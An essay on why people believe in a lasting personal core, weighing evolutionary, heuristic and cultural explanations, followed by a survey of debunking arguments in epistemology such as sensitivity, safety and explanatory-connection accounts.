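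These wasps seem to treat a repainted nestmate as a stranger. So animals can maintain a social order by recognizing one another from appearance alone.

Some monkeys also know how other individuals are related. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played a young vervet monkey's scream to groups of females from a hidden loudspeaker. The young monkey's mother looked towards the loudspeaker for longer than the other females did, and they tended to look at her. In a later experiment, vervets paid more attention to an unrelated monkey's call for help if that monkey had recently groomed them, as we would expect if they return favours. But like the rhesus monkeys that matched voices to faces, the vervets only had to remember facts about particular animals.

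### Guessing at hidden motives

People also try to work out why someone did what she did, as you did when Nadia wouldn't lend you the drill. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to test whether this benefits those who do it. Some simulated players were selfish and valued only their own gains. Others were altruistic and valued everyone's gains equally. A third type, the Bayesian Reciprocator, valued its own gains fully and each partner's gains in proportion to the probability it assigned to that partner being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. It started with a probability of one half and revised this after every action it observed.

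In one of their games, Alice can pay 1 to give Bob 3. If Alice keeps her money at the start, Bob infers that she is probably selfish. If she keeps it after Bob has just refused to help her, he can't be as sure, because a reciprocator might have done the same. If she pays even though he refused, she is probably an altruist. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, would respond to both of Alice's refusals the same way.

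When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let the strategies compete in simulated evolution, the Bayesian Reciprocator beat the simple rules and sustained cooperation in a wider range of games and with more accidental errors. This is good evidence that an agent can benefit socially from assuming unseen causes, though the simulations show only what could have evolved.

The Bayesian Reciprocator also assumes something a little like a core. It updates as if its partner's preferences were fixed, so it attributes everything the partner does to one hidden, unchanging cause. But many players can have the same preferences, so preferences aren't what makes Alice that particular player. The assumption that preferences are fixed is also true only because the simulation doesn't have players change type while they are dealing with each other.

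### Would believing in an unchanging core have helped?

Real people do change, and assuming that they don't could be harmful. If you had decided after borrowing the ladder that Nadia was generous at heart and always would be, you might have kept doing her favours for years after she stopped returning them. You would have lost a good neighbour if you had decided after the drill that she was mean at heart. Similarly, in the model of reciprocity, a defector could do one favour and then exploit anyone who never revised a good first impression. In that model, it helps to recognize an individual who still exists and to know what she tends to do. This is useful only if people's dispositions are fairly stable, but nothing about a person has to stay the same for life.

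A believer in cores could avoid these mistakes by saying that Nadia's core is something deeper than her generosity, perhaps a soul, which stayed the same when she became bitter. But then the belief doesn't help you predict whether she will lend you a drill, so it is hard to see how selection could have favoured it for making such predictions, or kept it accurate.

Belief in an unchanging core might still have been a useful approximation. Quillien notes that people don't change a lot over time, and if you deal with a neighbour only a few times, you lose little by assuming that she won't change at all. That assumption may also take less effort than estimating how quickly each of her traits will change. However, a mind that expected people to change slowly would make predictions at least as good, without having to suppose that anything in Nadia had been there all along.

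## Could the belief be a by-product, or learned?

Belief in an unchanging core could have evolved even if it never helped anyone. For comparison, animals whose blood carried oxygen well left more offspring. The molecule that carries the oxygen is also red, but its color didn't help them. Biologists call the carrying of oxygen an adaptation, meaning a trait selected for its effects, and the redness a by-product, meaning a trait that came along with an adaptation.

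People might instead learn the belief from one another, as they learn to read. Writing is too recent for selection to have shaped brains for it, though reading relies on eyesight and language, which did evolve. A belief can also have several of these origins at once. A child might look for hidden causes because doing so helped her ancestors, form a vague feeling that people have something deep inside them, and learn from her grandmother to call it a soul.

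Different evidence would favour each explanation. If the belief is an adaptation, it should do some job better than a simpler trait would and develop reliably in very different surroundings. If it is a by-product, it should be stronger in people who have more of the trait it came from, and it should appear even where it is no use. If it is learned, it should vary with what the people around the learner believe.

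### Why do people drink orange juice at breakfast?

The custom of drinking orange juice at breakfast owes more to advertising by the California Fruit Growers Exchange, which had too many oranges in the early twentieth century, than to the sharp taste that many people would say wakes you up. Similarly, the *Ladies' Home Journal* recommended blue for girls and pink for boys in 1890, though pink may now seem a naturally feminine colour.

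Cimpian and Salomon, in *The inherence heuristic* (2014), propose that such mistakes come from a mental shortcut. When people wonder why something happens, they search their memories quickly, and the first things they recall are mostly lasting features of the things involved, such as the taste of the juice. They rarely think of old advertising campaigns, even if they have heard of them. They then accept the first plausible explanation they can build from what they recall. Because that explanation is about what orange juice is like, the custom seems natural and hard to imagine otherwise.

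The same shortcut would apply to people. If a woman fidgets, observers tend to conclude that she is an anxious person and forget that she has exams this week. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias, and Cimpian and Salomon regard it as one case of the inherence heuristic. Someone who explained all of Nadia's favours this way would think of her as generous by nature and find it hard to imagine her being anything else. This could explain why people think of a core as unchanging, which is hard to explain by the usefulness of the belief.

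Children may come to believe in essences through more general habits of thought. A child who wonders why lions have manes and hunt gazelles may find no good answer, but still feel that something about lions explains it. Since she already believes that animals move because of what is inside them, she concludes that the cause is something inside lions. On this account, natural selection need not have favoured essentialism. The child needs only curiosity, a memory that recalls some facts more easily than others, and a reluctance to think for longer than necessary.

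To test the link with essentialism, Salomon and Cimpian asked 323 adults how far they agreed with statements like the claim that it seems natural for a red traffic light to mean stop. They also asked how far genes determine the traits of groups such as girls or Catholics, or how far the members of such groups share some underlying reality. People who agreed more with the first set of statements tended to essentialize the groups more. The correlation was 0.39, so one score accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in the other. It remained above 0.33 when the researchers controlled for nine other measures of thinking style, personality and ideology. People who did better on a reasoning test agreed less with statements like the one about traffic lights, and in another experiment people found built-in explanations more plausible while they were busy with a second task. We would expect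 both results if people are using a shortcut.

Some researchers have proposed that essentialism is a specialized adaptation for reasoning about biological species, and that people later applied it to ethnic groups. That proposal gives no reason to expect opinions about traffic lights to correlate with opinions about girls, so the correlation favours the by-product explanation. But it doesn't show that the shortcut comes first. To test that, Cimpian and Salomon suggest measuring children's reliance on the shortcut at age 3 and their essentialism at age 4, to see whether the earlier score predicts the later one.

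### Could a shortcut tell Nadia from her double?

Cimpian and Salomon count a feature of an object as inherent if a perfect duplicate of the object would share it. An orange's shape is inherent, but its having been washed in a sink is not, because the duplicate might never have been near a sink. By this test, an individual essence isn't inherent either. A perfect duplicate of Nadia would share all her inherent features and still be someone else, so none of those features could make her Nadia. The heuristic may therefore lead people to believe in a deep and lasting character, but it gives them no reason to believe in something that only one person could have.

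In a commentary published with the article, Bruce Hood, one of the researchers behind the copying-machine studies, makes the related objection that the proposal deals only with the essences of kinds, not those of individuals. In their reply, Cimpian and Salomon accept that their heuristic doesn't explain how people keep track of one thing as it changes, an ability they think may grow out of visual attention. They suggest that the heuristic might explain the belief that something physical makes an individual the one it is, but leave that argument for another occasion.

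The philosopher Michael Strevens doubts that children start by placing essences inside things. Keil, who devised the story of the painted raccoon, also told children about an animal that looked and acted like a horse but had the insides and ancestry of a cow. Children took longer to reach the answer "cow" than they did to reach "raccoon", and were less sure of it, although a child who thought that a cow's essence was inside it should find the two cases equally easy. Strevens suggests that children believe only that a raccoon stays a raccoon, and that being one makes an animal look and behave in certain ways. If children think about people similarly, a child could believe that Nadia stays Nadia, and that being Nadia explains what she does, without supposing that there is anything in particular inside her.

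### Learning from the world and from other people

People may learn from experience to favour built-in features, without needing a special shortcut. Muhammad Ali Khalidi and Joshua Mugg note that weight, shape and material are easy to perceive, and usually explain more about how an object behaves than its owner or location does. The same may be true of persons, since a shy man is shy in many places and his shyness explains a good deal of his behaviour. But experience wouldn't teach anyone that orange juice belongs at breakfast because of its taste, so such learning can't account for all the evidence.

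People could also learn essentialism from each other. Cimpian and Salomon think this unlikely, because researchers who recorded parents talking with their children heard very little about essences. In another commentary, Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe object that parents' conversation is only a small part of what children are exposed to. Newspapers write about "the male brain" or "the criminal brain", and in experiments, people essentialized gender and race more after reading about their supposed genetic basis. Four-year-olds are too young to read such articles, but they may well hear that someone is kind deep down, or that they should be themselves.

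People also vary widely in how far they essentialize. Christopher Olivola and Edouard Machery describe a study in ten countries that asked, for example, whether a lemon is still a lemon after a chemical has changed its taste and appearance but not its genes. The share of people who gave the essentialist answer ranged from under 10 per cent in one country to over 70 per cent in another. In a further study, rewording the question also changed people's answers. Some of this variation may reflect how people use words more than what they believe, because people can agree about what has happened to a lemon and still disagree about whether to call it one. Even so, the variation counts against the idea that essentialism develops in the same way everywhere.

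Belief in a personal core varies widely, from the Americans and Hindus who mostly accepted one to the Tibetan monks and nuns who firmly denied it. Learning must explain a large part of that difference. It is less clear that learning explains why anyone first believed in a core, or why the idea is popular in places as different as Varanasi and the United States. Perhaps people accept the idea easily because it resembles the explanations they already give for other things. The experiments by Christy and colleagues fit this suggestion, since reading an article about gender strengthened people's belief in their own core.

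### What is a raccoon for?

Quillien's account and the inherence heuristic both explain why people would believe in essences that cause a thing's visible features. Rose and Nichols argue in *Explanation by essence* that when people think about animals, they usually have a different kind of essence in mind, one that includes what a thing is for. In their earlier work, people thought a bee altered to look like a spider was still a bee if it kept making honey and pollinating flowers, but not if it started spinning webs and catching insects.

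In the first of three experiments, 150 adults saw pictures of either four artifacts, such as a can opener, or four animals, such as a raccoon. For each picture, they named the features that make the thing what it is and explained why it has them. For artifacts, 79 per cent of the answers gave only a purpose, and none gave only an underlying cause. People overwhelmingly gave purposes for the animals too, although they could have mentioned a cause such as DNA. In the third experiment, which used randomly chosen kinds, people again preferred purposes for living things but gave causes for some non-living ones, such as lead and oxygen.

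These results are weaker evidence against the idea of a hidden cause than they may seem. The researchers counted an answer as a purpose if it said that a feature helps the animal survive. But saying that raccoons have sharp claws for climbing gives a purpose for the claws, not for raccoons. People can also answer a "why" question with a purpose while assuming that there is a cause as well.

The second experiment is the most relevant to individual people. Participants explained differences between species by giving purposes, but they often explained differences within a species by mentioning causes such as DNA. Nadia and her brother belong to the same species, so even if Rose and Nichols are right about raccoons, people may still think that a hidden cause makes Nadia the way she is.

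### Why would the core be good?

People tend to think the true self is good, though neither a hidden cause nor a shortcut in memory has to be. One proposal is that they believe this because they want it to be true. If my best actions come from who I really am and my worst from tiredness or bad company, I can think well of myself whatever I do. If so, people should judge their own true selves more favorably than other people's, as Lee and Feldman's participants did.

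Wishes can affect what people think is innate. Eric Uhlmann and colleagues describe experiments in which people read that their country was in decline, which tends to make them defend its social arrangements. They then became more willing to accept innate explanations of the differences between men and women when these differences were presented as permanent, but rejected such explanations when the differences were presented as changeable. However, wanting to think well of oneself doesn't explain why people are generous about fictional strangers. It is also hard to see why the most misanthropic Americans in De Freitas and colleagues' study would want a reformed stranger to be good deep down.

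Another proposal is that the belief helps people cooperate. Two neighbours who return favours but never forgive will permanently stop helping each other after a single misunderstanding. If each believes that the other is decent underneath, they have a reason to try again. But if the belief helps in this way, it should affect what people expect of each other. The misanthropes held it too, yet still expected worse of the reformed man than other participants did.

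The belief that the true self is good could also be a by-product of how people think about kinds. The psychologist Sandeep Prasada notes that we think dogs are supposed to have four legs, so we think something is wrong with a dog that has three. We may think it is good for dogs to wear collars, but we don't think anything is wrong with a dog that doesn't wear one. If people think of kindness as they think of a dog's four legs, a cruel man will seem to lack something a person should have, and to recover it when he becomes kind. Purposes set similar standards, so we think a can opener is bad if it can't open cans.

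Applying this idea to the true self is speculative, but it fits the results well. If the idea is right, people who disagree about how to live would also disagree about which changes reveal the true self, as liberals and conservatives did. People would also judge strangers' true selves generously, as well as their own. But the idea explains only a standard that everyone shares, not anything that makes Nadia different from other people.

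### Planning for one's own future

All these explanations are mainly about how we think of other people and things. Each of us also has a sense of being someone who lasts, which may have a separate origin. Selection favours animals that protect their own future, as Parfit observed, but an animal can do this without thinking about itself. A snail, for example, withdraws into its shell when it feels pain and comes out when it is hungry.

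Controlling a body may require a sense of self. In *Never forget where you came from*, Moore and Gottlieb quote the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2020) as writing that evolution in animals "puts a premium on coherent action". A fox can't chase a rabbit and run from a dog at the same time, and when it runs, it must not mistake the movement of its own head for movement in the trees. Godfrey-Smith thinks that beyond a certain point, an animal can act effectively as a unit only if it has a sense of itself as one. This sense is tacit at first and may become more explicit as behaviour grows more complex.

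Elijah Millgram (2025), whom Moore and Gottlieb also quote, argues that someone who tries to build a self will either already be committed to the main features of personal identity over time or have good reason to add them. For example, a robot that makes a plan on Monday must still treat the plan as its own on Tuesday, or it will never finish anything that takes more than a day.

In *Evolution and the Self*, the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that the self evolved for a different purpose, to unite separate abilities such as sight, speech, memory and pain. McGinn's main argument that the self is an adaptation and not a by-product is that it exists and isn't a social construct, so it must serve some biological purpose. That doesn't follow, because a real biological trait can be a by-product, as the redness of blood is. The proposal is also about what unites a mind at one time. A creature's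 abilities could work together today even if it had no idea that it existed yesterday, so the proposal doesn't explain the belief that the self persists.

A more specific argument comes from LessWrong, an online discussion forum. A contributor to the thread *Lesswrong Philosophy and Personal Identity* suggests that our brains plan using the question "if I do this, what do I expect to experience as a result?", and that the answer motivates us more than abstract reasoning does. Kaj_Sotala (2013) makes a similar case in *An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation and personal identity*. A commenter called Giles restates it in terms of designing a machine that learns by repeating whatever brought it a reward, with an added part that plans using a model of the world. The model contains many objects, so it must label one of them "self" for the planner to identify which is supposed to get the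 reward. Another commenter, abramdemski, adds that even a planner without the reward system would need the label to identify which arms and eyes in the model are its own.

This is a good argument that a planner needs to represent itself, but not that it must believe it will persist. A third commenter, someonewrongonthenet, claims to plan well while believing that each self lasts only a moment. This commenter cares about the later selves who will inherit the present one's memories, and calls this "self-altruism". But planning this way means planning for a long series of selves who share one body and one bank account. It is simpler to represent them as one person, so selection may well have produced minds that do so.

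The label also carries no information about what it labels, much like the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where you are and looks the same whether you are eight or eighty. We might mistake the sameness of the label for the sameness of something inside us, in which case belief in a core would be a by-product of planning. But the lay Tibetans, who mostly denied having a core, presumably plan for next year like everyone else. If planning inclines people to believe in a core, teaching can apparently overcome that, at least in what they say.

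### Can anyone test these histories?

Critics often complain that nobody can go back and check evolutionary explanations. Flexible explanations are also hard to test, even when they concern minds we can study today. In a commentary on the inherence heuristic, James Hampton remarks that its main weakness may be its ability to explain almost any pattern. But each explanation here makes predictions that could prove false.

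| Explanation | What it predicts people will believe | What would count against it | Support so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation for keeping track of people (Quillien) | Continuity | Infants and social animals that can't follow individuals | Good for continuity, weak for a core |
| Inherence heuristic (Cimpian and Salomon) | A deep character that seems fixed | Children who essentialize before they give other built-in explanations | Moderate for groups, indirect for persons |
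| Purpose-based essences (Rose and Nichols) | A core that sets a standard | People who think in terms of purposes being no likelier to see the true self as good | Good for animals, speculative for persons |
| Wishful thinking | A good core, especially one's own | People being just as generous about others as about themselves | Weak as a full explanation |
| Help with cooperation | A good core in other people | The belief making no difference to trust or forgiveness | Weak |
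| Cultural learning | A core wherever people teach one | Children believing in a core that nobody around them mentions | Good for differences between groups, weak for the belief's origin |
| Planning with a represented self | Continuity of oneself | People who plan normally without any sense of lasting | Plausible, with little direct evidence |

The evidence from other species fits some of these accounts better than others. Apes can keep track of a piece of banana even when it is disguised. The inherence heuristic account doesn't require them to do more than this, because an animal that doesn't look for explanations has no use for essences. Rakoczy and Cacchione, who trace essentialism back to this kind of tracking, doubt that infants could use the heuristic, because making up explanatory stories seems to depend on language. Cimpian and Salomon reply that the heuristic doesn't require language.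 Rakoczy and Cacchione's account would be hard to reconcile with evidence that infants explain things by built-in features before they can track objects, such as a duck or a ball, by kind.

The findings on Tibetan monks and nuns give some support to the planning explanation. If anticipated experience moves people more than abstract reasoning does, years of studying the doctrine of no-self could change what someone says about a personal core without removing their fear of death. Nichols and colleagues found roughly this, but they also found that the monks and nuns were more afraid than the other participants, which the planning explanation doesn't predict.

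The hardest explanations to tell apart are that people learn to believe in a core and that they tend to believe in one unless they learn not to. One test would be to ask lay Tibetans whether they have a core self while they try to remember a long number. If they tend to believe in a core but what they have been taught suppresses that tendency, they should say yes more often when distracted. If they never had the tendency, the distraction should make little difference.

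## How can explaining a belief undermine it?

Suppose you believe everything in a book about events on a distant planet. A friend then shows you that it is a novel whose author had no information about any distant planet. You should stop believing it, although you have learned nothing about the planet. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, uses this example to introduce a kind of argument that philosophers have directed at beliefs about morality, numbers, colours, gods and even trees. If an evolutionary history of belief in a personal core counts against that belief, it presumably does so in the same way.

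Korman finds a common form in these arguments. Filled in for morality, it looks like this:

1. Moral facts do not explain our moral beliefs.
2. If moral facts do not explain our moral beliefs, then those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our moral beliefs are not justified.

Korman calls step 1 the explanatory premise and step 2 the epistemic premise. In the case of the novel, the explanatory premise is that nothing on the planet influenced what the author wrote.

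A debunker can defend the explanatory premise by giving a complete explanation of the belief that leaves out the facts the belief is about. For instance, parents who thought they ought to feed their children probably had more surviving descendants than parents who didn't. This would explain why we have the belief, whether or not there is any such duty. Alternatively, the debunker can argue that the facts couldn't explain anything. Platonists think numbers are abstract objects with no effects. If they are right, numbers can't have influenced what we believe about them.

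The argument about morality is sceptical, because its conclusion applies to everyone's moral beliefs. Other debunking arguments are conditional and apply only to people who hold a certain theory. A debunker might tell Platonists that, given what they think numbers are, they should regard their belief that 7 is prime as unjustified. Since hardly anyone would give up arithmetic to save Platonism, this is in effect an argument against Platonism. Someone who thinks numbers depend on human minds can accept the argument and keep their arithmetical beliefs.

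### Is this the genetic fallacy?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring that a belief is false just from its origin. The Greek poet Xenophanes observed that people imagine gods who look like themselves, and said that horses would draw gods like horses if they could draw. This may make us trust the Greeks' picture of their gods less, but the picture could still be accurate.

A debunker can avoid this fallacy by concluding only that a belief lacks support. *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* compares two cases in which you seem to remember eating a durian, a spiky tropical fruit, for breakfast. In the first, a friend says she watched you eat it. In the second, she says she watched you take a drug that wipes out recent memories and creates vivid false ones of eating unusual fruit. You learn where your belief came from in both cases, but only the second gives you a reason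 to give it up. Even then, the belief could be true, since you may have both taken the drug and eaten a durian.

Philosophers call information that removes a belief's justification a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, whereas an undermining defeater only takes away the reason for holding it. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, give the example of witnesses who say they saw you commit a robbery in Tiberias. You could rebut their claim by proving that you were in another town at the time. If you instead proved that the witnesses were in another town, you would undermine their testimony but leave open whether you committed the robbery.

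Losing support for a belief can have nearly the same effect as gaining evidence against it. Most people are innocent of any given robbery, so without the witnesses, the judge should think you probably are too. How confident you should be after a successful debunking depends on how likely the belief was to begin with and whether you have other evidence for it. For example, if you find durian rind in your kitchen bin, you can go back to believing you ate a durian.

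Debunking can also help someone who already has an argument that a belief is false. Philosophers who deny that anything is really coloured face the obvious objection that tomatoes look red. If they can show that tomatoes would look red to us whether or not anything has a colour, this objection becomes much weaker.

### Would you have believed it anyway?

The epistemic premise needs a defence, since it isn't obvious why the lack of an explanatory connection should matter. One common defence is that without the connection, you would have believed the same thing even if it had been false. In an example from *No need to get up from the armchair* (Baras, 2020), you read 12:06 on a stopped clock. Even if it happens to be 12:06, you would have believed it was 12:06 at any other time too. Philosophers call such a belief insensitive.

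The definition of sensitivity has to hold fixed how you formed the belief. Suppose a grandmother sees her grandson and concludes that he is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. But she would have relied on their word rather than her eyes. Looking at him would have shown her that he was ill, so her actual belief is sensitive.

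Richard Joyce, one of the philosophers who use evolutionary arguments to challenge moral beliefs, makes this kind of charge. He thinks natural selection would have led humans to make moral judgements whether or not there were any moral truths.

However, insensitivity can't be a problem in every case. In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke (2020) discuss someone who knows in the ordinary way that Omar has new shoes and infers that she isn't mistaken about this. The inferred belief is insensitive, because she would still have held it if she had been mistaken. Yet nobody would expect her to give it up for that reason.

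Another way to defend the epistemic premise is to argue that you could easily have been wrong. A belief is safe if you couldn't easily have formed a false belief on the question in the same way. Suppose you learn that you once took a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a certain claim or its opposite. Your belief may be true, but the pill could as easily have given you the opposite one, so it isn't safe. The philosopher Michael Ruse raises a similar worry about evolution, suggesting that we might have evolved to think we should hate our neighbours when really we should love them (reported in Hopster 2018, *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*).

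Debunkers also argue that some beliefs could be true only by coincidence. If you used a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers, to find out who has a crush on you, you would have to be very lucky to be right. But Korman points out that we can have good evidence that a coincidence has occurred. A teacher who sees from the register that all thirty students in a class are called Sam should believe it, however unlikely it was. The owner of the 8-ball has no such evidence of having got lucky, apart from the 8-ball itself. Some defenders of morality reply that they can check their moral beliefs against their intuitions and find that they did get lucky, but this seems rather like using the 8-ball to check its own reliability.

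### What if the claim couldn't have been false?

Sensitivity and safety are awkward tests for claims that, if true, are necessarily true. Mathematical claims are like this, and claims about the nature of persons may be too. In another of Korman and Locke's examples, Lois has a powerful intuition that Goldbach's conjecture is true (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes). She then watches a video in which a hypnotist tosses a coin to decide whether to give her this intuition or the opposite one, and gives her this one. She should clearly stop trusting her intuition.

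But if the conjecture is true, it could not have been false, so there is no possible situation in which it is false and Lois believes it. On an influential view of David Lewis's, every statement about what would have happened if something impossible had been the case is automatically true. That includes the statement that Lois wouldn't have believed the conjecture if it had been false, so on this view her belief counts as sensitive. Many philosophers now reject Lewis's view, and it would be strange if Lois could keep her belief just by accepting it.

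Safety gives the right answer about Lois, because the coin could easily have landed the other way. *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat* (Korman and Locke, 2021) tests safety with a case that has no coin. Fred believes Fermat's Last Theorem because he remembers a mathematician telling him that someone had proved it. He then learns that his informant was actually a member of the Fermat Society, not a mathematician. The Society's members are descendants of Fermat who know nothing about any proof, but they tell everyone that the theorem has been proved because they profit from its fame. They picked Fred because he likes to impress people with mathematical trivia, and they always succeed with the people they pick.

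Fred should stop believing the theorem until he has a better source. (Andrew Wiles did prove it in the 1990s, but that has nothing to do with why Fred believes it.) Yet the theorem couldn't have been false, and Fred couldn't easily have escaped the society. As long as he assumes the theorem is true, he can conclude his belief is safe.

Clarke-Doane and Baras think a better definition of safety can deal with cases like this. They defend a principle called Modal Security, according to which evidence can undermine a belief only by giving us reason to doubt that it is safe or sensitive. They also say that a belief is safe only if you couldn't easily have been wrong about *similar* questions. Suppose Jan uses a computer to check whether numbers are prime, then learns that it was stuck for the last ten and would have called any number prime. All ten happened to be prime. None of them could have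 failed to be prime, and the stuck computer wouldn't easily have given a different answer. But Jan could easily have typed in 15 and formed a false belief, so his beliefs about the ten numbers are unsafe.

Whether this helps with Fred depends on how we describe his method. If his method is to believe whatever the Fermat Society says about mathematics, it could easily give him false beliefs on other questions, but it couldn't if his method is to believe only what they say about this one theorem. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Clarke-Doane and Baras admit they have no solution, but fairly reply that nearly every theory of knowledge faces it. Still, we are sure that Fred should give up his belief before we have decided how to describe his method, which suggests that something other than a lack of safety makes us sure.

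### Which connection do we need?

Korman and Locke think Fred's belief loses its justification simply because he now knows that he doesn't believe the theorem for any reason connected with its truth. They think the missing connection matters in itself, not as a sign that the belief is unsafe or insensitive. The difficulty is saying what kind of connection a justified belief needs.

We can't require that a justified belief be explained by the fact it is about. You are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, though tomorrow's sunrise can't have caused that belief. Belief in the requirement may also fail to meet it, because a fact about justification may not explain why anyone believes that justified beliefs need a certain connection with the facts. Korman replies that the requirement could still be true, but that debunkers who think facts of this sort never explain beliefs can't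 consistently rely on it.

A natural improvement is to allow the belief and the fact to share a cause. The earlier positions and motions of the Earth and the sun explain both tomorrow's sunrise and your belief that it will happen. But this is too permissive. Suppose Nysha reads that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, and later learns that the author made everything up. The Big Bang helps explain both her belief and any butterflies there are in Namibia, but it does nothing to justify her belief.

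Excluding such remote causes would not rule out an example from Korman and Locke, in which the cause is nearer. A neuroscientist who knows no physics but likes the words "proton" and "streak" gives Jack a tendency to infer that there is a streak in a cloud chamber whenever a proton has gone through it. Jack hears from a reliable source that someone has just fired a proton through a chamber, and he concludes that there is a streak in it. The proton caused the streak and also led to Jack's belief, but once Jack learns where his tendency came from, he should no longer trust it.

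They propose that the facts you treat as your reasons must support your belief, given everything else you ought to accept. You treat past sunrises as your reason for expecting another, and they do support that belief. Nysha's reason was that a book reported butterflies in Namibia, which isn't much of a reason once she knows the author was making things up. The firing of the proton supports Jack's belief in a streak only if protons leave streaks.

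The restriction to your reasons is needed because a fact can help you form a belief without being your evidence for it. Suppose Sonya sees a switch labelled "lights" in the "on" position and concludes that the lights in the room are on, though the light she sees by could be coming through a skylight. She then learns that the switch controls a different room. If the lights in her room are on, they help explain her belief, since they let her see the switch. But her reason for the belief was the position of the switch, which no longer supports it.

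This proposal handles all the cases, but to apply it we must already know which facts support which beliefs, and people who disagree about a debunking argument are likely to disagree about this too. Korman and Locke accept that their proposal leaves part of the problem unsolved, and say that questions about when beliefs lose justification *should* depend on questions about support.

### How can someone defend a debunked belief?

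The most direct reply is that the explanatory premise is false because the facts do explain the belief. If redness is just a way of reflecting light, then a tomato's redness explains why it looks red to us. A believer in God could say that God knows the moral facts and guided our evolution so that we would come to know them too. Alternatively, if being red consists in looking red to people like us, then our experiences explain which things are red, and it is no surprise that we are usually right. Korman calls all these replies explanationist. Each requires a substantial view about what the facts are, which not everyone who has the belief will want to accept.

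Philosophers such as David Enoch also reply that a third factor explains both the moral facts and our beliefs about them. Feeding children helps them survive. This makes feeding them good, since survival is good, and it also explains why selection favoured parents who thought doing so was good. Our belief would then match the moral fact without either having influenced the other.

This reply assumes that survival is good, which is the sort of belief the debunker is questioning. Korman and Locke reject the reply, but they don't object to that assumption. If we could never rely on a belief that someone had questioned, a single determined sceptic could leave us with no justified beliefs. We also can't show that our eyesight is reliable without using our eyes or another sense, yet we are entitled to trust it until we have reason to doubt it. They think that anyone who admits that moral facts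 have no part in explaining their moral beliefs does have reason to doubt those beliefs. Such a person is like Jack, who can tell a good story about how a proton caused both the streak and his belief, but only by relying on the tendency he has just learned to distrust.

Minimalists reject the epistemic premise, saying that a belief can be justified without any explanatory connection to the facts. They think justification depends instead on whether we could easily have been wrong. Feeding children could hardly have failed to be good, and our ancestors could hardly have evolved to think it wasn't, so the belief that it's good is safe in this sense. Some philosophers similarly argue that any consistent mathematical beliefs we might have had would be true of some mathematical objects.

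Clarke-Doane and Baras try to explain why this sounds too easy. If you learn that you are hallucinating a glass of water, you stop believing that there is water in front of you. They suggest that it matters that no water explains your experience only because people who hallucinate water are usually wrong about whether there is any. Numbers and moral facts may have no effects, so on their view we should ask directly whether our beliefs about them are reliable, not whether those beliefs have an explanatory connection with the facts. This is a good account of hallucination, but it doesn't make it easier to say that Fred may go on believing the theorem.

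### Do the details of the history matter?

Baras argues that we can assess one important argument that evolution undermines our moral beliefs without knowing how those beliefs evolved. The argument targets robust moral realists, who think that moral facts are independent of what we think and are not part of the natural world. They typically also think that these facts have no effects. Debunkers argue that these realists' moral beliefs are insensitive.

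According to Baras, we can settle whether moral beliefs are sensitive to the moral facts without empirical evidence. If a sensitive belief needs a causal link with the facts, then moral beliefs are insensitive, because realists already say that moral facts cause nothing. But perhaps it is enough that our beliefs would have been different if the facts had been. In that case, the answer depends on whether we may assume that our moral beliefs are true. If we may not, we have nothing to check them against, and since they are only one of countless possible sets, they are very unlikely to be the true one.

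If we may assume that our basic moral beliefs are true, we have to ask whether they are sensitive, meaning that we would not have held them if they had been false. Take the belief that pain is bad, which could not have been false. On Lewis's view, any claim about what would have been so in an impossible situation is trivially true, so this belief is automatically sensitive. On a rival view, it is not sensitive, because if pain had not been bad, everything else would have been the same, including our brains, and we would still have thought that pain was bad. A biologist could not tell us whether we may assume that our moral beliefs are true, or which view of impossible situations is right.

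Derek Parfit suggested a case in which a discovery about a belief's origins would clearly matter. We learn that a hypnotist tossed a coin to decide whether we would believe that incest between siblings is wrong. Baras replies that this discovery is troubling because the belief has no connection with the truth, not because we could have believed otherwise. If a hypnotist had meant to change our belief but got stuck in traffic, we could easily have ended up with the opposite belief, yet we would have no reason to give up the one we have. And if the coin had been bound to land as it did, the discovery would be just as troubling. Robust realists don't need science to learn that the belief lacks a connection with the truth.

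The best reply comes from Hopster, who wrote before Baras and argues that the evolutionary details matter even for moral realism. Ruse's worry about hating our neighbours, Hopster notes, depends on whether we could easily have evolved to make different judgements, which is at least partly an empirical question. Clarke-Doane and Baras concede in a footnote that if the history of our moral beliefs could easily have gone differently, we quickly get a reason to think the beliefs could have been different too. The hypnotist in traffic is a poor parallel because hypnosis would have been a new way of forming a belief, whereas a slightly different evolutionary history might have produced different judgements by the same kind of process. So Baras may be right that the evolutionary details don't affect whether moral beliefs are sensitive, but they can still affect whether those beliefs are safe.

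Hopster also notes that some realists think true moral judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce. The philosopher Sharon Street replies that a better scientific explanation is that certain judgements helped because of how they made people behave, whether or not they were true. Realists who think that moral facts have no effects have already conceded this point, but for other realists it matters which account fits the evidence better.

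Debunkers also need some explanation of this kind to be true. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on whether morality evolved in the ways that Street and Joyce propose. If it didn't, and no other explanation can take the place of theirs, a debunker would have to argue that moral facts couldn't explain anything, and that argument doesn't rely on evolution.

Baras's conclusion is also limited to arguments against all our moral beliefs at once, and to facts that have no effects. Durians do have effects, including memories of eating them, so whether you should trust your memory of eating one for breakfast depends on whether your friend saw you eat it or take the drug.

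## Is debunking legitimate in metaphysics?

Suppose someone chips the nose off a statue, and you judge that the statue still exists. This judgement is harder to check than a memory of breakfast, because a friend who saw the same chipped statue can't settle the question by telling you what she saw. Metaphysicians nevertheless treat such judgements as evidence, and many would reject a theory that implied that chipped statues cease to exist. A debunker who could explain why we make these judgements, without assuming that they are true, might be able to take that evidence away.

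### What are intuitions evidence of?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman separates two projects that metaphysicians often treat as one: describing how people ordinarily think about what exists, and finding out what really exists, even if ordinary thought is wrong. Goldman thinks intuitions are excellent evidence about ordinary thought but doubts that they are evidence about what really exists.

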